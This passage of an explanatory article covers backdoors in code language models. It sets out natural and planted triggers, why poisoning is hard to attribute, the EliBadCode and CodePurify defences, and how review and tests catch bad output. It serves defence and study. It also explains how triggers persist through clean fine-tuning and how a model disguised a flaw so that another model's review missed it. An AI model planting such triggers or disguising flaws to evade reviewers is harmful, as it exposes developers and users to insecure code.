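|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18–57% | 1–10% | 2–9% |
| CodeT5 | 3–10% | 7–22% | 1–6% |
| UniXcoder | 62–74% | 1–5% | 1–4% |
| StarCoder-1B | Not tested | 3–8% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Not tested | 4–10% | Not tested |

They also trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5 and tried three of the small model's triggers on GPT-3.5. Only one worked, and it worked 12 percent of the time.

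Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from coincidences in the training data. In CodeBERT's code-search and summarising tasks, each trigger Chen and colleagues examined contained at least one word that appeared unusually often with the target answer. Removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing its other words. Changing seven training settings, such as the learning rate, made little difference.

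Many of the triggers were strings of unrelated words that a programmer would be unlikely to use by accident. Others looked more like reasonable associations than backdoors. For example, a search model ranked insecure code higher for a query about files after the researchers gave a variable a file-related name. They acknowledge that the line between a natural backdoor and a legitimate clue is not always clear.

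### Proving intent and finding the culprit

Suppose a tester discovers that an unusual variable name from the date library makes a code model get leap years wrong. The maintainer might have planted the association, or the name might have long appeared in the library next to an old calendar rule that is correct for only some dates. The model could behave the same way in both cases.

A trigger's strength can suggest whether it was planted, but can't prove it. When Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in the defect-finding models for comparison, the triggers worked nearly 100 percent of the time. In CodeBERT's internal representations, code with a planted trigger also formed separate clusters, while code with a natural trigger stayed mixed with ordinary code. But CodeBreaker's planted backdoors worked in fewer than half of the suggestions in its main test, a lower rate than the strongest natural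 trigger reached.

Insecure output is weak evidence of poisoning, because clean models also write insecure code. Even if a tester could show that somebody had planted a backdoor, the model's answers wouldn't identify the person. CodeTracer might lead a company to the files responsible, but those files might be copies in someone else's project, or the bad code might have come from a contributor or an intruder using the maintainer's account.

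An audit of the training run could help rule out the developer as the source of the poisoning. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an independent auditor to confirm that a developer used the data and settings it declared. Each check takes about a third as long as the training step it verifies. The method is less useful against an aggrieved author, because a developer who unknowingly collected the author's poisoned files could declare them, train on them and still pass.

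Retraining the model without the suspect files would provide stronger evidence. If the behaviour disappeared, the files would probably have caused it, but that still wouldn't show that their author meant any harm. Retraining a large model would also be very expensive. An author's public complaints about AI would be poor evidence against them, because so many authors have complained.

### Repairing the model

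*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents EliBadCode, a method designed to remove planted backdoors. Chen and colleagues later used it to search for natural ones. EliBadCode uses about 30 clean examples of each kind to search for a short name that makes the model give the same wrong answer to them. It then fine-tunes the model to give the right answer when that name is present. This requires the model's weights, so a customer who can only send requests can't use it.

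The researchers tested EliBadCode on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, with three attacks and three tasks. For one attack on the defect-finding models, it cut the attack's average success rate from 99.76 to 2.64 percent. They reported an accuracy loss of 0.01 percent, but their detailed results show a loss of about 1.2 percentage points. The hardest of the three attacks still worked about 10 to 16 percent of the time on the two classification tasks, finding defects and recognising copied code. EliBadCode also worked on StarCoderBase-1B, leaving attack success rates of 3 and 5 percent on those tasks.

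Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the three smaller models on the same amount of clean data without the recovered trigger. In the classification tasks, the two backdoors they tested this way still worked more than 92 percent of the time. Clean training slowly weakened a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, but a developer evidently can't rely on it to remove one.

Chen and colleagues found that most defences against natural backdoors gave inconsistent results and sometimes strengthened a trigger. Fine-tuning against the triggers they had found worked much better, cutting the triggers' average success rate in defect detection to 3 percent. But it is not guaranteed to protect against a trigger that the search missed.

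*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) suggests a way round this for general language models. Removing one backdoor can suppress others, so a developer could plant a backdoor of its own and then remove it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), however, cites evidence that repairs often leave traces of a backdoor, and it considers attackers who try to reactivate them.

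A developer can also clean the model's input without changing the model. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that hides each name and statement in a program in turn and measures how much the model's confidence changes. When the code contains a trigger, one part has most of the effect on the answer, instead of many parts each having a little as in clean code, so the entropy of the changes is low. The tool then replaces the suspicious part with an ordinary alternative that a language model suggests.

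Without a defence, the attacks used to test CodePurify succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time on average. The table shows their average success rates with CodePurify.

| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 44% | 4% |
| Recognising copied code | 18% | 17% |
| Repairing bugs | 2% | 3% |

The models' ordinary scores fell by at most about 1.5 points. But the tool has to query the model once for every name and statement, so a function with 20 names and 30 statements needs about 50 extra queries. Mu and colleagues tested only these two small models, which are not comparable to a current coding agent. Neither EliBadCode nor CodePurify would help against poison that has no trigger and only makes a model worse.

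### Checking the code instead

Programmers can check the code a model writes without knowing whether anyone poisoned the model. Review, tests and security scanning can catch a planted flaw, a mistake learned from an old tutorial, or an error the model made by itself.

Tests are good at catching the kind of damage a protester is most likely to cause. If a poisoned model writes code that gets leap years wrong, a test that uses 29 February will fail. Tests are less useful against hidden security flaws, because a program that skips the check on a secure connection still fetches the right page in normal use.

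Conventional security scanners find simple flaws but missed CodeBreaker's disguised ones. Newer language models are much better at finding disguised flaws. Yan and colleagues gave several of them 300 insecure snippets, half disguised to get past conventional scanners and half to get past GPT-4. Without a hint about what to look for, GPT-4 found 12 percent of the flaws disguised against it, while GPT-5 mini found about 95 percent. All the snippets were insecure, so the test doesn't measure how often these models would wrongly flag secure code.

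Attackers can use newer models too. The researchers had GPT-5 disguise a flaw, and GPT-5.6 Sol then worked out what the code did but reported no vulnerability. A human reviewer might still have questioned the code because it was too complicated for such a simple task.

A company that records which model wrote each piece of code and what its reviewers rejected is more likely to notice a recurring flaw. It can then stop using the model for that kind of work and send the examples to the model's developer, without having to show that anyone planted the flaw.
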